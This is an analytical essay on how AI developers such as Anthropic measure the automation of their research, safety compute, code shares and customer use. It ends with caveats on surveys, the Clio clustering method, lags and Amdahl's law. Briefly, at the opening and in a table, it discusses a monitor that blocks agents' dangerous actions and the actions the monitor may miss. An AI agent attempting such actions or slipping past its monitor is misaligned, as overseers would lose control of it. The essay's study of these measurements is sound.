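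Changes over time will be as hard to interpret as the current levels. Blocks could rise because Claude is behaving worse, engineers have given agents access to more sensitive systems, or somebody has tightened the monitor's rules. Infobae reports Anthropic's view that individual agents rarely misbehave but that a single decision could have larger consequences as automation increases. A count that gives every blocked action equal weight wouldn't show this increase in severity. Sorting the blocked actions by how much damage they could have done would help.

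### Compute for safety

In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its AI R&D compute to safety work, which includes alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The share was about 12% for AI-driven AI R&D. Ghaffary reports the two figures as a range of 6 to 12% for "safety monitoring", but they are shares of different totals, and monitoring isn't the same as safety research.

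The two shares together put a limit on a figure that Anthropic might prefer to keep private. If AI-driven R&D makes up a fraction *f* of all R&D compute, and safety's share of the rest is *s*, then

$$0.06 = 0.12f + s(1-f)$$

Since *s* can't be negative, *f* can't be more than one half, so AI-driven work used at most about half of the company's R&D compute that week. If it used a quarter, safety's share of the remaining compute was 4%. The limit is approximate because the published shares are rounded, and it assumes the AI-driven work is part of the R&D total.

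Safety's share of AI-driven work is twice its share of the total, which might mean that safety researchers hand over more of their work to agents. The large training runs might also contribute to the difference. If they count as ordinary R&D rather than AI-driven work, they would lower safety's share of the total without anyone doing less safety research.

Anthropic considers both estimates conservative, according to Business Today. The company also cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of how much a developer focuses on safety, because safety research can take a lot of people's time but less computing power than training a frontier model. This caveat is reasonable, since a researcher who spends a month reading transcripts uses almost no compute, while training another large model uses an enormous amount. But it also makes it hard to tell what a good number would be. A developer could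 double its safety share by running its safety experiments wastefully or by delaying a training run for a week.

A single week is also a short sample. Large training runs start and stop, so safety's share might be 4% in one week and 10% in another even if the same people were doing the same research. Monthly figures, together with the number of staff who work on safety, would be more informative.

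### Shares of code

A few months before the index, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code's research preview in February 2025. Company leaders have also estimated 90% or more. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the higher estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the lower figure covers only lines merged to production that the company's software can attribute to Claude.

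The company calls the lower figure conservative because its software fails to recognise some of Claude's code, and because the remaining lines include code that other programs generate automatically. Suppose engineers merge 1,000 lines and the software attributes 800 to Claude. If automatic tools generated 100 of the other 200, Claude wrote 800 of the 900 lines that those tools did not generate, or 89% rather than 80%.

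The eightfold rise in merged code per person since 2024 supports this explanation. If people had written the 20% that Claude didn't, they would have been writing 1.6 times as much code as they did in 2024, while also supervising Claude. That is hard to believe, especially as one employee reported not having written any code for about five months. If people wrote no more than they did in 2024, they wrote at most one line in eight, and Claude or other software wrote at least 87.5% of the code. The calculation is rough because the two figures may not cover exactly the same engineers or code.

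If Anthropic's counts are right, the claim that Claude writes most of the company's production code is well supported. But the claim covers only the share of code, and a high share need not mean a large gain in productivity. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate code of very low value.

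Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It argues that the rise still indicates acceleration, because it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, so they have no reason to pad their code. This addresses deliberate padding, but not the wordy or low-value code that METR considered in its July note.

Code shares are also a poor measure of how much help Claude needed. Anthropic measures this separately, using the success rate of Claude Code sessions. A Claude judge counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic warns that changes in what people ask for can move the rate in the short term. Such changes could also affect it over longer periods. People may learn which tasks Claude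 does well and stop giving it the others, which would raise the rate. They may also give it harder tasks as they come to trust it, which would lower the rate.

### Why the figures don't rank companies

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

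The two companies' percentages cannot be compared directly because they have different denominators. Claude succeeds without corrections in 76% of its hardest sessions, while OpenAI's agents work without intervention in fewer than half of their successful long tasks. Suppose a company's agents attempt 100 tasks and complete 80, and people intervene in 45 of those 80. The success rate is 35% under a rule like the one for Claude Code sessions, which counts only tasks completed without help, and 80% if tasks completed with help also count. The intervention rate among successful tasks is 56%.

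The tasks also differ. An open-ended session with Claude Code might last twenty minutes, while OpenAI's figure covers only tasks of several hours, which give an agent more chances to go wrong. A high intervention rate at OpenAI would not rule out AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, since a person may correct course at that level. A task could also need no intervention and still be at AL3 if a person had divided it into small pieces beforehand.

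OpenAI's announcement also describes a capability, whereas the 26% describes how a company does its daily work. A developer could have a system that can complete a days-long research task but rarely use it, because it costs too much or researchers prefer their own methods. Another developer could use a weaker system for nearly everything.

Companies' totals wouldn't be comparable even if they used the same method, because they do different mixes of work. Suppose AI leads 40% of the engineering and 10% of the research at each of two developers. At the first, engineering makes up 80% of the work and research the rest, so AI leads 34% overall. At the second, engineering makes up 40%, so AI leads 22%. The first looks much more automated, although AI leads the same share of each kind of work at both. Companies could avoid this problem by publishing separate results for each kind of work.

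Anthropic hopes that other developers will publish comparable figures. According to Campbell, it thinks they could reproduce the index and third parties could validate the results. To make the figures comparable, the developers would need to agree on the task categories, the weights and the boundary between levels. It would also help if each company's judge rated some of the others' tasks, since Claude and an OpenAI model might apply the same wording differently. Until then, the figures are more useful for tracking one company over time than for comparing companies, provided the company doesn't change its method.

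### Surveys of staff

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

The last condition usefully excludes work that people took on only because AI reduced the effort involved. In April 2026, for example, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Nobody would have spent that long on them, so counting the work as four years saved would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

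The condition is also difficult to apply because respondents have to imagine the same months without AI and then estimate the ratio of their real output to the imagined one. Anthropic notes that many may not have thought carefully about the biases and subtleties involved, and expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower. It still finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

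A Redwood Research author points to a tension with another of Anthropic's claims. The company estimated that doubling its overall progress through staff productivity alone would take a gain about ten times larger than the fourfold one it observed, or about fortyfold. The author doubts that staff could work forty times faster while the company only doubled its pace, and guesses that a fivefold acceleration of labour would be enough. If so, a real fourfold gain would already bring Anthropic close to a doubling. Either the staff overestimated their gain, or their "output" isn't what the calculation requires, or Anthropic underestimates how much extra labour speeds up research. The first seems the most likely, since people tend to overestimate such gains.

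METR tested such self-reports in a 2025 randomised trial and found that software developers misjudged how AI affected their own speed. It randomly chose which tasks each developer did with AI and which without, so it could measure the tools' effect on completion time and compare that with what the developers believed. Anthropic cites METR's research as a reason to think the figures from its own poll may be too high.

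The trial doesn't directly contradict the poll. Someone can misjudge their speed on an individual task and still be right that AI helps a great deal overall, for instance by letting them run several agents at once. Models have also improved a lot since 2025. But the trial still shows that people who do a job every day can misjudge a tool's effect, and polling more people doesn't correct the error if they all err in the same direction. A poll of 1,300 people would have given Anthropic a more precise median, but not necessarily a more accurate one.

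Survey errors matter more when a company uses the answers to argue that its models are safe. Anthropic did this in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It objected to the survey's sample and questions, and found that Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

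One answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks ten researchers whether a model could do their job. Nine answer no, and one leaves the question blank. Saying "None of our researchers thinks so" would be an overstatement, because the one who didn't answer may have been unsure. If that person would have answered yes, 10% of the sample disagrees with the company's conclusion. Even if all ten answered no, the true share of researchers who would answer yes could be as high as 26%, because at that share a sample of ten would still contain no yes answers one time in twenty.

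METR also criticised the report's logic. Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't fully automate R&D, but AI could substantially speed up AI research before then, which could also be dangerous. A survey only about full replacement would miss such a speed-up. Besides a better survey, METR recommended other kinds of evidence that could give earlier warning.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key domain. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the report. It published a second version of its review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

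In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had extensive non-public data for the review and for the assessment of AI R&D acceleration it published alongside. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for that assessment.

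Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations regular access of this kind. They would work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk staff, and their tasks would include monitoring the figures it published in September. For the automation index, they could rate a sample of tasks themselves and recalculate the 26% with different weights. They could also look for dangerous actions among those the monitor allowed, and check whether the July week was typical.

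## What can a company measure about use in the rest of the world?

Developers can count users, tokens and revenue from their login, metering and billing records, without looking at what anyone does with a model. To learn what people use it for, they have to analyse the conversations.

### Users, tokens and revenue

*Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini chatbot passed one billion monthly users in October 2026, up 350 million, or about 54%, in a year. A monthly count includes everyone who used the product at least once in the month, however much they used it. OpenAI usually gives weekly counts for ChatGPT, which miss many occasional users, so the two companies' figures aren't directly comparable. Adding them together would also overstate the total number of users, because many people use more than one chatbot.

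Google also reports token counts. Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that its APIs were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, more than four times as many as a year earlier. The newer rate is about 46 trillion tokens a day. Rijo reports 40% growth over the latest three months. A year at that rate would multiply traffic by about 3.8, so growth in the last quarter was close to the year's average.

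Google's token count grew much faster than its user count, but this doesn't show that the average Gemini user now asks for more. The billion users are people who open an app, whereas the API traffic comes from customers' software. A hospital that runs a million old records through the API overnight adds many tokens but no app users.

Token and user counts can also change by different amounts within one product, because some requests take far more text than others. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that work conversations about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. If the median conversation counts as one unit, a hundred people who each ask for an explanation use about 20 units in total. If ten of them build an app instead, the same hundred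 people use about 48.

Agents widen the gap because they reread earlier material as they work. An agent that starts with 50,000 tokens of code and takes 20 steps may process a million tokens while writing only a few thousand. A developer that counts the reread text every time will report a far larger total than one that counts it once. A phone maker that puts a chatbot on every new handset might create the opposite gap by bringing in a hundred million people who each ask one short question a week.

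Revenue is an indirect measure of paid use. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the nine months to 30 September 2026, about $17 billion of it in the third quarter, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). It took in $4.59 billion in all of 2025. Most of the money comes from businesses that pay by the token, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and the company also sells subscriptions. Per-token revenue follows use fairly closely until prices change. If Anthropic halved its prices and customers doubled their use, revenue would stay the same. Subscription revenue depends on the number of subscribers, however much each of them uses Claude, and revenue doesn't reflect use on the free plan.

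Revenue can, however, show that existing customers are using a product more, which a count of customers can't. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026. For every $100 that customers spent a year earlier, the same customers now spent about $900, after subtracting those who spent less or left. The number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year also rose, from more than 950 to more than 11,900. Some of the extra spending may have gone on more expensive models rather than more use.

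### Classifying conversations that nobody reads

Conversations with a chatbot can contain medical problems, trade secrets and quarrels with a spouse, so developers have reason to keep their staff from reading them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) presents a system in which AI models read the conversations and staff see only descriptions of large groups of them.

If a tenant asks Claude to help her write to her landlord about damp in the bedroom, her conversation may be in the random sample that Clio draws first. A model then reads the conversation and extracts attributes such as the language, the number of turns and what the user wanted. It is instructed to leave out names and other identifying details, so it might describe what the tenant wanted as "draft a complaint to a landlord about housing conditions".

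Clio then converts each of these short summaries into an embedding, a list of numbers that places summaries with similar meanings close together. A standard method called k-means sorts the embeddings into *k* clusters. It looks for *k* central points that make the distances from the summaries to their nearest centres as small as possible:

$$\min_{c_1,\ldots,c_k} \sum_{i} \min_{j} \lVert x_i - c_j \rVert^2$$

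Here $x_i$ is the embedding of summary *i* and $c_j$ is the centre of cluster *j*. The tenant's summary would probably be near summaries of other letters to landlords, including ones that never use the word "damp".

Another model reads some of the summaries in each cluster, compares them with similar summaries outside it, and writes a title and description. Clio drops any cluster that comes from too few conversations. It also drops any that comes from too few accounts, because one person could hold hundreds of conversations about the same private subject. A model also checks the descriptions for anything that might identify someone. Finally, Clio groups related clusters under broader headings. An analyst might see that "letters about rented housing" belongs under "legal and administrative help", along with its share of the sample, but not the tenant's letter itself.

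The choice of *k* affects what the analyst can find. Too few clusters merge the landlord letters with general legal help, and too many split them into groups below the minimum size.

Minimum cluster sizes protect privacy by hiding rare uses, including some important ones. If a company samples one conversation in 100 and requires 50 accounts per cluster, an activity would usually stay hidden unless about 5,000 accounts took part, assuming one conversation each. Such a system could reveal a widespread new kind of fraud but not three people trying to make a weapon.

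Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and Clio recovered the mix of topics with about 94% accuracy. Real conversations are probably harder to sort, since people change the subject and leave things unexplained.

Clusters are good for discovering uses that nobody thought to ask about, but they can change from one sample to the next. Anthropic therefore also has models answer fixed questions about each conversation, so that analysts can compare the answers over time. In January, Anthropic (2026) introduced a set of these questions called "primitives". They cover the skills of the user and the AI, the complexity of the task, how much autonomy Claude had, whether it succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, coursework or personal.

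The June edition added a question about what each conversation produced, with more than 30 possible answers. Explanations were the most common, at 17% of conversations in Claude's chat product and Cowork, its agent for general office work. Documents and reports made up 15% and guidance 11%.

Anthropic also now samples a small share of conversations continuously, whereas each earlier edition drew on seven days of them. The new data show how misleading a single week could be. On 14 April, the day before US tax returns were due, and again on the 15th, tax questions were about eight times as common as on an average day in May. In a week with two such days and five average ones, their share would be about three times its usual level. The March edition (Anthropic, 2026) sampled conversations from 5 to 12 February, when Claude Opus 4.6 was released and some people may have been trying it out rather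 than doing their usual work.

Outsiders see much less of this detail than the company does. Anthropic can now track use by the hour, but in mid-November 2026 its public dashboard was still marked as last updated on 26 June.

### The Anthropic Economic Index

The index matches conversations to the tasks in O\*NET, the US database of jobs, to show which kinds of work people use Claude for. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 34% of conversations on Claude's website in November 2025 and 46% of API traffic. Anthropic found more than 3,000 different work tasks on the website, but the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations there.

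The index also separates automation, where Claude completes a task with little input from the user, from augmentation, where the user learns, refines the work over several rounds or asks for feedback. On the website, augmentation led by 56% to 41% in January 2025. *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, the September edition by Appel, McCrory and colleagues, showed automation ahead in August. By November augmentation was ahead again, by 52% to 45%. Anthropic concluded that the August figure had overstated the speed of a real trend towards automation, and suggested that new features, such as memory between conversations, had encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively.

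That explanation is plausible, but the product people choose also affects how much they delegate. In Anthropic's June data, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while the median such session in Claude Code had one human prompt. If bloggers who like to delegate moved from chat to Claude Code, the chat figures would show more augmentation even though nobody had changed how they worked.

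To compare places, Appel and colleagues introduced the Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI):

$$\text{AUI}_c = \frac{\text{region } c\text{'s share of Claude use}}{\text{region } c\text{'s share of the working-age population}}$$

A country with 5% of the use and 2% of the working-age population has an AUI of 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. A value of 1 means that use is in proportion to population. The January edition gives the example of Denmark, at 2.1. In the June update, Australia ranked first of 121 countries at 6.40, while Uruguay scored 1.89, Brazil 0.96 and Haiti 0.14, according to El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* (2026). The ratio of two countries' scores is the ratio of their use per working-age person, so Australia's use per working-age person was about 46 times Haiti's.

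Since the AUI compares shares, it can't show whether use is growing. If every country doubled its use, no score would change. If one country's use grew by half while the world's use doubled, that country's score would fall by a quarter. The scores also depend on which countries are in the comparison. If the analysts left out countries that together have a fifth of the working-age population and almost no Claude use, the example country's share of the population would rise from 2% to 2.5%, and its AUI would fall from 2.5 to 2.

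An AUI doesn't count users either, so a country where a few programmers use Claude all day could have the same score as one where many people use it occasionally. The geographic data Anthropic published in January covered only the website, so a Danish bank that sent millions of requests through the API would not have raised Denmark's score.

The January edition used the AUI to estimate how quickly differences between US states might disappear. Its model relates the AUI of state *s* in one quarter to its AUI in the previous quarter:

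$$\ln \text{AUI}_{s,t} = \alpha + \beta \ln \text{AUI}_{s,t-1} + \varepsilon_{s,t}$$

If $\alpha$ is zero and $\beta$ is below 1, each state moves towards an AUI of 1, and it moves faster when $\beta$ is smaller. Anthropic estimated $\beta$ at about 0.77. At that rate, a state with an AUI of 2 would fall to about 1.7 after three months and 1.1 after two years. Overall, the company estimated that states could reach equal use per person in two to five years, about ten times as fast as important technologies spread in the twentieth century.

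This is a bold forecast from a single three-month change, and Anthropic says it can't rule out much slower convergence. Temporary swings could also produce part of the effect. A state that had an unusually busy week in August would tend to look more ordinary in November even without any lasting change, which would lower the estimate of $\beta$. Several more quarters of data would help distinguish a lasting trend from such swings.

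Conversations also don't reliably show who is using a model. Anthropic surveyed Claude users in 2026 and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to samples of their sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Some of this gap may come from who chose to answer the survey. But managers also write emails, analyse data and build spreadsheets, so an analyst who guessed people's jobs from their tasks would get many managers' jobs wrong.

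### ChatGPT's messages and Claude Code's sessions

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, economists from OpenAI and universities, analysed more than a million conversations. By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. Automated tools removed personal information and models then classified the messages, so the researchers didn't read them. The team checked the classifiers against people's judgements of public chatbot conversations. This is a good way to test classifiers without reading customers' messages, although people whose conversations are public may not be typical.

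Personal use grew faster than work use. In the year to June 2025, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from about half to more than 70%. The team found that this came more from existing users changing their habits than from new users being different. Most conversations involved practical guidance, looking for information or writing, and only about 4% of messages concerned programming.

Neither this result nor Anthropic's 34% shows how much of all AI use is programming. The studies count different things, since one classifies messages and the other classifies conversations by task, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Programmers also seem to make up more of Claude's users than of ChatGPT's. The ChatGPT study covered only consumer accounts, so its results describe how people use ChatGPT at home and on personal accounts at work, and leave out companies that use OpenAI's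 models through the API.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides the most detailed public evidence on programming. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The sample averages fewer than two sessions per person, although users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. It therefore shows the overall mix of work, but not how one person's use develops.

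A model read each session and classified it by which of nine kinds of work best described it. About 56% of sessions consisted of writing, fixing or testing code, or directing other agents. Another 17% involved operating software, such as deploying a program or monitoring a system. Anthropic compared these labels with telemetry, the technical data that Claude Code records automatically. In more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or changing code, the telemetry showed that lines of code had changed. This is useful independent evidence, but it tests only the simplest part of the classification, not whether the model correctly distinguished repairing a program from adding to it.

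The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months, while the combined share for writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. The number of debugging sessions may still have risen. If total sessions doubled, for example, 19% of the new total would be more than 33% of the old one.

The study also estimated who makes the decisions. For each session, a model listed the meaningful decisions and assigned each one to Claude or to the user. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it. A simple count gives every decision equal weight, so choosing which product to build could count the same as choosing which test must pass.

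The measured success rate of Claude Code sessions depended heavily on how success was defined. Under the strictest definition, a session counted only if the model rated it a success and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the task or explicit confirmation from the user. Among users whom the model rated as having at least intermediate expertise in the task, 28% to 33% of sessions met this standard. If partial success also counted, the figure was 91% to 92%. For novices, the two figures were 15% and 77%.

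Anthropic interprets the gap between novices and others as evidence that knowing a subject helps people direct an agent. It compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of user, so the gap isn't simply due to experts choosing easier kinds of task. But models judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around. A user might therefore have been rated more expert because the session went smoothly. Asking users about their experience before they started would avoid this.

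The evidence of success also depends on people's habits. Among sessions that produced code, managers had slightly higher rates of verified success than software engineers. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at directing an agent, or may be more likely to tell Claude when they have what they wanted.

### What the developer doesn't see

Some business customers' contracts require the developer to delete their prompts and answers straight away, or forbid it from analysing them. The developer still counts these customers' tokens to bill them, but it can't classify what the tokens were for. If banks, hospitals and law firms insist on such terms more often than other customers, a study of the remaining conversations will underestimate financial, medical and legal use. The ChatGPT study also left out people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their conversations.

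Sales through other companies create an even larger gap in Anthropic's data. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud services, bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. This business brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). The API data in the Economic Index cover only requests routed directly through Anthropic, so they exclude the use behind almost half of the company's revenue.

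The growth of cloud sales can also distort trends. Suppose insurers make up 20% of a developer's direct API traffic, and half of them start buying through a cloud service instead. If nothing else changes, insurers' share of the direct traffic falls to 11%, and they appear in the developer's index to be losing interest in AI when they have only changed suppliers. Cloud companies could supply some of the missing data by publishing totals by industry, which wouldn't require reading anyone's prompts.

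Developers know even less about how people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Meta has released many of its Llama models this way. The company can count downloads from the sites that report them, but it receives no record of what people then do with the models. A large company might serve a million customers from one download, while a programmer's automated test might download the same model a thousand times and never use it for anything else.

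Even for its direct customers, a developer may study only some kinds of use. The Claude Code study covered interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with the agent. It left out sessions that other programs start automatically, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. The study found that people make most of the planning decisions, but their share would presumably be lower if automated sessions were included.

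A developer's records also end with the conversation. Anthropic can see that a user saved a piece of code but not whether anyone ran it a month later. The transcript could look the same whether a student copied an explanation into an essay or came to understand it. In Anthropic's survey, 86% of respondents said Claude had made their work faster, and 69% said it had improved the quality. These answers cover effects outside the transcript, but Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period it studied, so the survey would have missed most people who had tried Claude and found it useless.

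How often people use AI for a task doesn't show how much the task matters to their work, either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the Claude sessions in a study of 207,049 sessions on research use. But the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to research results. Counting sessions gives a conversation that leads to a good research idea the same weight as one that changes the colours on a chart.

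### What outside surveys add

A survey of the general population can reach people and companies that a developer's logs miss, including those that use a competitor's model, run an open-weight one or don't use AI at all. The US Census Bureau questions a large sample of firms every two weeks for its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, and since 2023 it has asked them whether they use AI.

The bureau originally asked businesses whether they had used AI in producing goods or services during the previous two weeks. A bakery whose owner used a chatbot to write job advertisements could reasonably answer no, because the chatbot didn't help make bread. In late 2025 the bureau began asking whether businesses had used AI in any business function. The share of firms answering yes rose from about 10% to between 17% and 18%.

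Most of that jump probably came from the new wording, since firms are unlikely to have adopted AI so quickly between two survey rounds. The new question seems closer to what most people mean by using AI at work, but joining the two series into one line would show adoption nearly doubling when the question changed. A survey can measure the effect of new wording by asking a random half of its sample the old question and the other half the new one at the same time.

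The share of firms that use AI also differs from the share of workers who do. A town with 90 firms of 10 people and 10 firms of 500 has 5,900 workers. If nine of the small firms and nine of the large ones use AI, 18% of firms use it, but those firms employ 78% of the workers. Far fewer than 78% of workers may use it, because a firm can report using AI if one person in its marketing department does.

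The person who fills in the form may not know about all the AI use in the firm. Employees may use a chatbot on their own phones without telling anyone, and software that the firm bought years ago may have gained AI features. A developer's logs would record some of this use, but not which firm it came from.

Surveys are most useful for explaining gaps in the logs. If only 1% of conversations with Claude involve legal work, lawyers may be avoiding AI, using another company's model, or buying Claude through a cloud service where Anthropic can't study their use. Anthropic could distinguish these possibilities by surveying law firms about which models they use, how they buy them, and what work they use them for.

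## Which conclusions can internal and external figures support?

Internal figures can show how much AI R&D a developer has automated, how heavily it relies on models that nobody else has, and how it oversees its agents. External figures can show how widely its products have spread, where economic effects might appear, and what misuse it has caught. It is also easy to read too much into each of these figures.

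| Figure | What it can help to show | Tempting conclusion that doesn't follow | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal: share of AI R&D that AI leads | How much of the work the developer has automated | Research is going faster by the same percentage | How long the work takes with and without AI |
| Internal: use of unreleased models | How much the developer relies on models the public can't get | Customers will gain as much once the model is on sale | Results from customers' own work |
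| Internal: share of agent actions that a monitor blocks | How often the monitor intervenes | Agents attempt dangerous actions only that often | Dangerous actions that the monitor missed |
| External: users, tokens and revenue | How far a product has spread | Its users have become more productive | A comparison with similar people who don't use it |
| External: tasks in customers' conversations | Where economic effects might appear | The economy gains all the time that Claude seems to save | Failures, and time spent checking |
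| External: accounts closed for misuse | Which kinds of misuse the developer catches | Few closed accounts mean little misuse | Misuse that nobody detects |
| Both: internal inference share | Whether the developer's own use is outgrowing its customers' use | A flat share means automation has stalled | Headcount, and what the staff produce |
| Both: release lag and capability gap | How far public evidence trails the developer's best model | A long lag means the developer is hiding a dangerous model | The reason for the delay |

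Accounting for failures can substantially lower an economic estimate. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the company roughly halved its forecasts after measuring how often Claude succeeds at different tasks, and that success was less common on complex work. If a report takes ten hours to write by hand and two with Claude, the apparent gain is fivefold. But if Claude fails three times in ten and the user then has to write the report by hand, the average time is five hours and the gain is twofold.

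### The internal inference share

A developer that wants to know whether its own use of AI is growing faster than its business has to compare internal with external inference. In the first year of a simple example, it spends 10 units of compute on inference for its own use and 90 on inference for customers. A year later, internal inference has grown to 40 units. What this means depends on the customers:

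$$\frac{10}{10+90} = 10\% \qquad \frac{40}{40+360} = 10\% \qquad \frac{40}{40+90} \approx 31\%$$

If external inference has also quadrupled, to 360 units, the internal share is still 10%, and company growth is enough to explain the increase. If external inference is still 90 units, the internal share has risen to 31%, so the developer has shifted towards using its own models. Someone who saw only the internal figure couldn't distinguish these cases.

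A constant share doesn't rule out further automation, though. If the developer with 40 and 360 units has only doubled its research staff, each researcher now uses twice as much inference as before. The share doesn't show this increase because customers' use grew as fast as the staff's, but dividing internal inference by the number of researchers would.

The internal share can also rise when nothing has changed inside the company. If a rival's price cut reduces external inference from 90 units to 40 while internal inference stays at 10, the internal share doubles from 10% to 20%. If instead a more efficient model halves the compute that customers need, but staff keep using the old one, the share rises from 10% to 18%. Chan and colleagues warn that market dynamics and investors' demands could heavily affect the split. A developer that is short of chips may have to choose between its customers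 and its researchers, and its choice may depend more on its finances than on what its agents can do. The internal and external amounts would therefore be useful alongside the share.

### Release lag and the capability gap

The release lag is the time between a developer's first internal use of a model and the model's public release. The capability gap is how much more capable the developer's best internal model is than its best public one on a given date.

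Anthropic's chart of merged code marks when staff got access to Mythos Preview separately from when the model was released. Without the mark for internal access, an increase in code soon after staff got the model would seem to have begun before the model that may have caused it.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. All three were still unreleased when METR published its report on 5 November, more than three months after the first finished training. METR also identified an unreleased model from 2022. An average lag between training and release, calculated only from released models, would omit the 2022 model and would be too low if developers tend to hold back some models indefinitely.

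The capability gap depends on both the lag and how fast models improve. If a developer's best model gains one point a month on some test and the public gets each model four months late, the public is four points behind. If progress doubles to two points a month and the lag stays the same, the gap grows to eight points. Even if the developer then cuts the lag to three months, the gap is six points, which is larger than the original four.

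Because of the lag, a change of pace may also show up late in public models. According to Infobae, Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 put the company's acceleration at 1.7 times, while METR estimated 1.9 times because it included newer, unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's commentary on METR's report, argues that someone with only the public models could still claim that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, but that the internal models rule this out. The internal models do count against that claim, but the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

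CSET suggests that a company may keep its best model to itself for longer if automated research has become important to its competitive advantage. A long lag between internal use and public release could also mean that the company is running more safety tests or waiting for enough chips to serve the model to customers. Publishing the reason along with the lag would be more informative.

### Why a share of work is not a speed-up

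Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the overall gain from speeding up part of a process. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI makes 26% of the work four times faster, that part takes 6.5% of the original total time, and the other 74% takes as long as before. The work as a whole then takes 80.5% of the original time, so it goes 1.24 times faster. Even if AI did its 26% instantly, the whole would go only 1.35 times faster. If AI makes 90% of the work ten times faster, the whole goes 5.3 times faster, and it would go ten times faster if AI did that 90% instantly.

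*p* has to be a share of the hours people would have needed without AI. Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D can serve as *p* only if the company weighted its tasks by those hours. The factor *s* has to include the time people spend writing prompts, checking the output and redoing what went wrong. The formula holds only if the tasks are done one after another, AI doesn't change which tasks need doing, and the quality of the work stays the same.

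The 26% also leaves out tasks that AI speeds up without leading. Suppose AI makes the work in 26% of the hours four times as fast and the work in another 64% one and a half times as fast, and has no effect on the last 10%. The work overall is then 1.69 times as fast. Most of the difference between this and 1.24 comes from modest help with work that people still lead, so a forecast based only on the work AI leads could be much too low.

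A large gain on one task may make little difference to a project. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Mythos Preview made the code run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. If a project spends 5% of its time waiting for such code, a 52-fold speedup shortens the project by about 5%.

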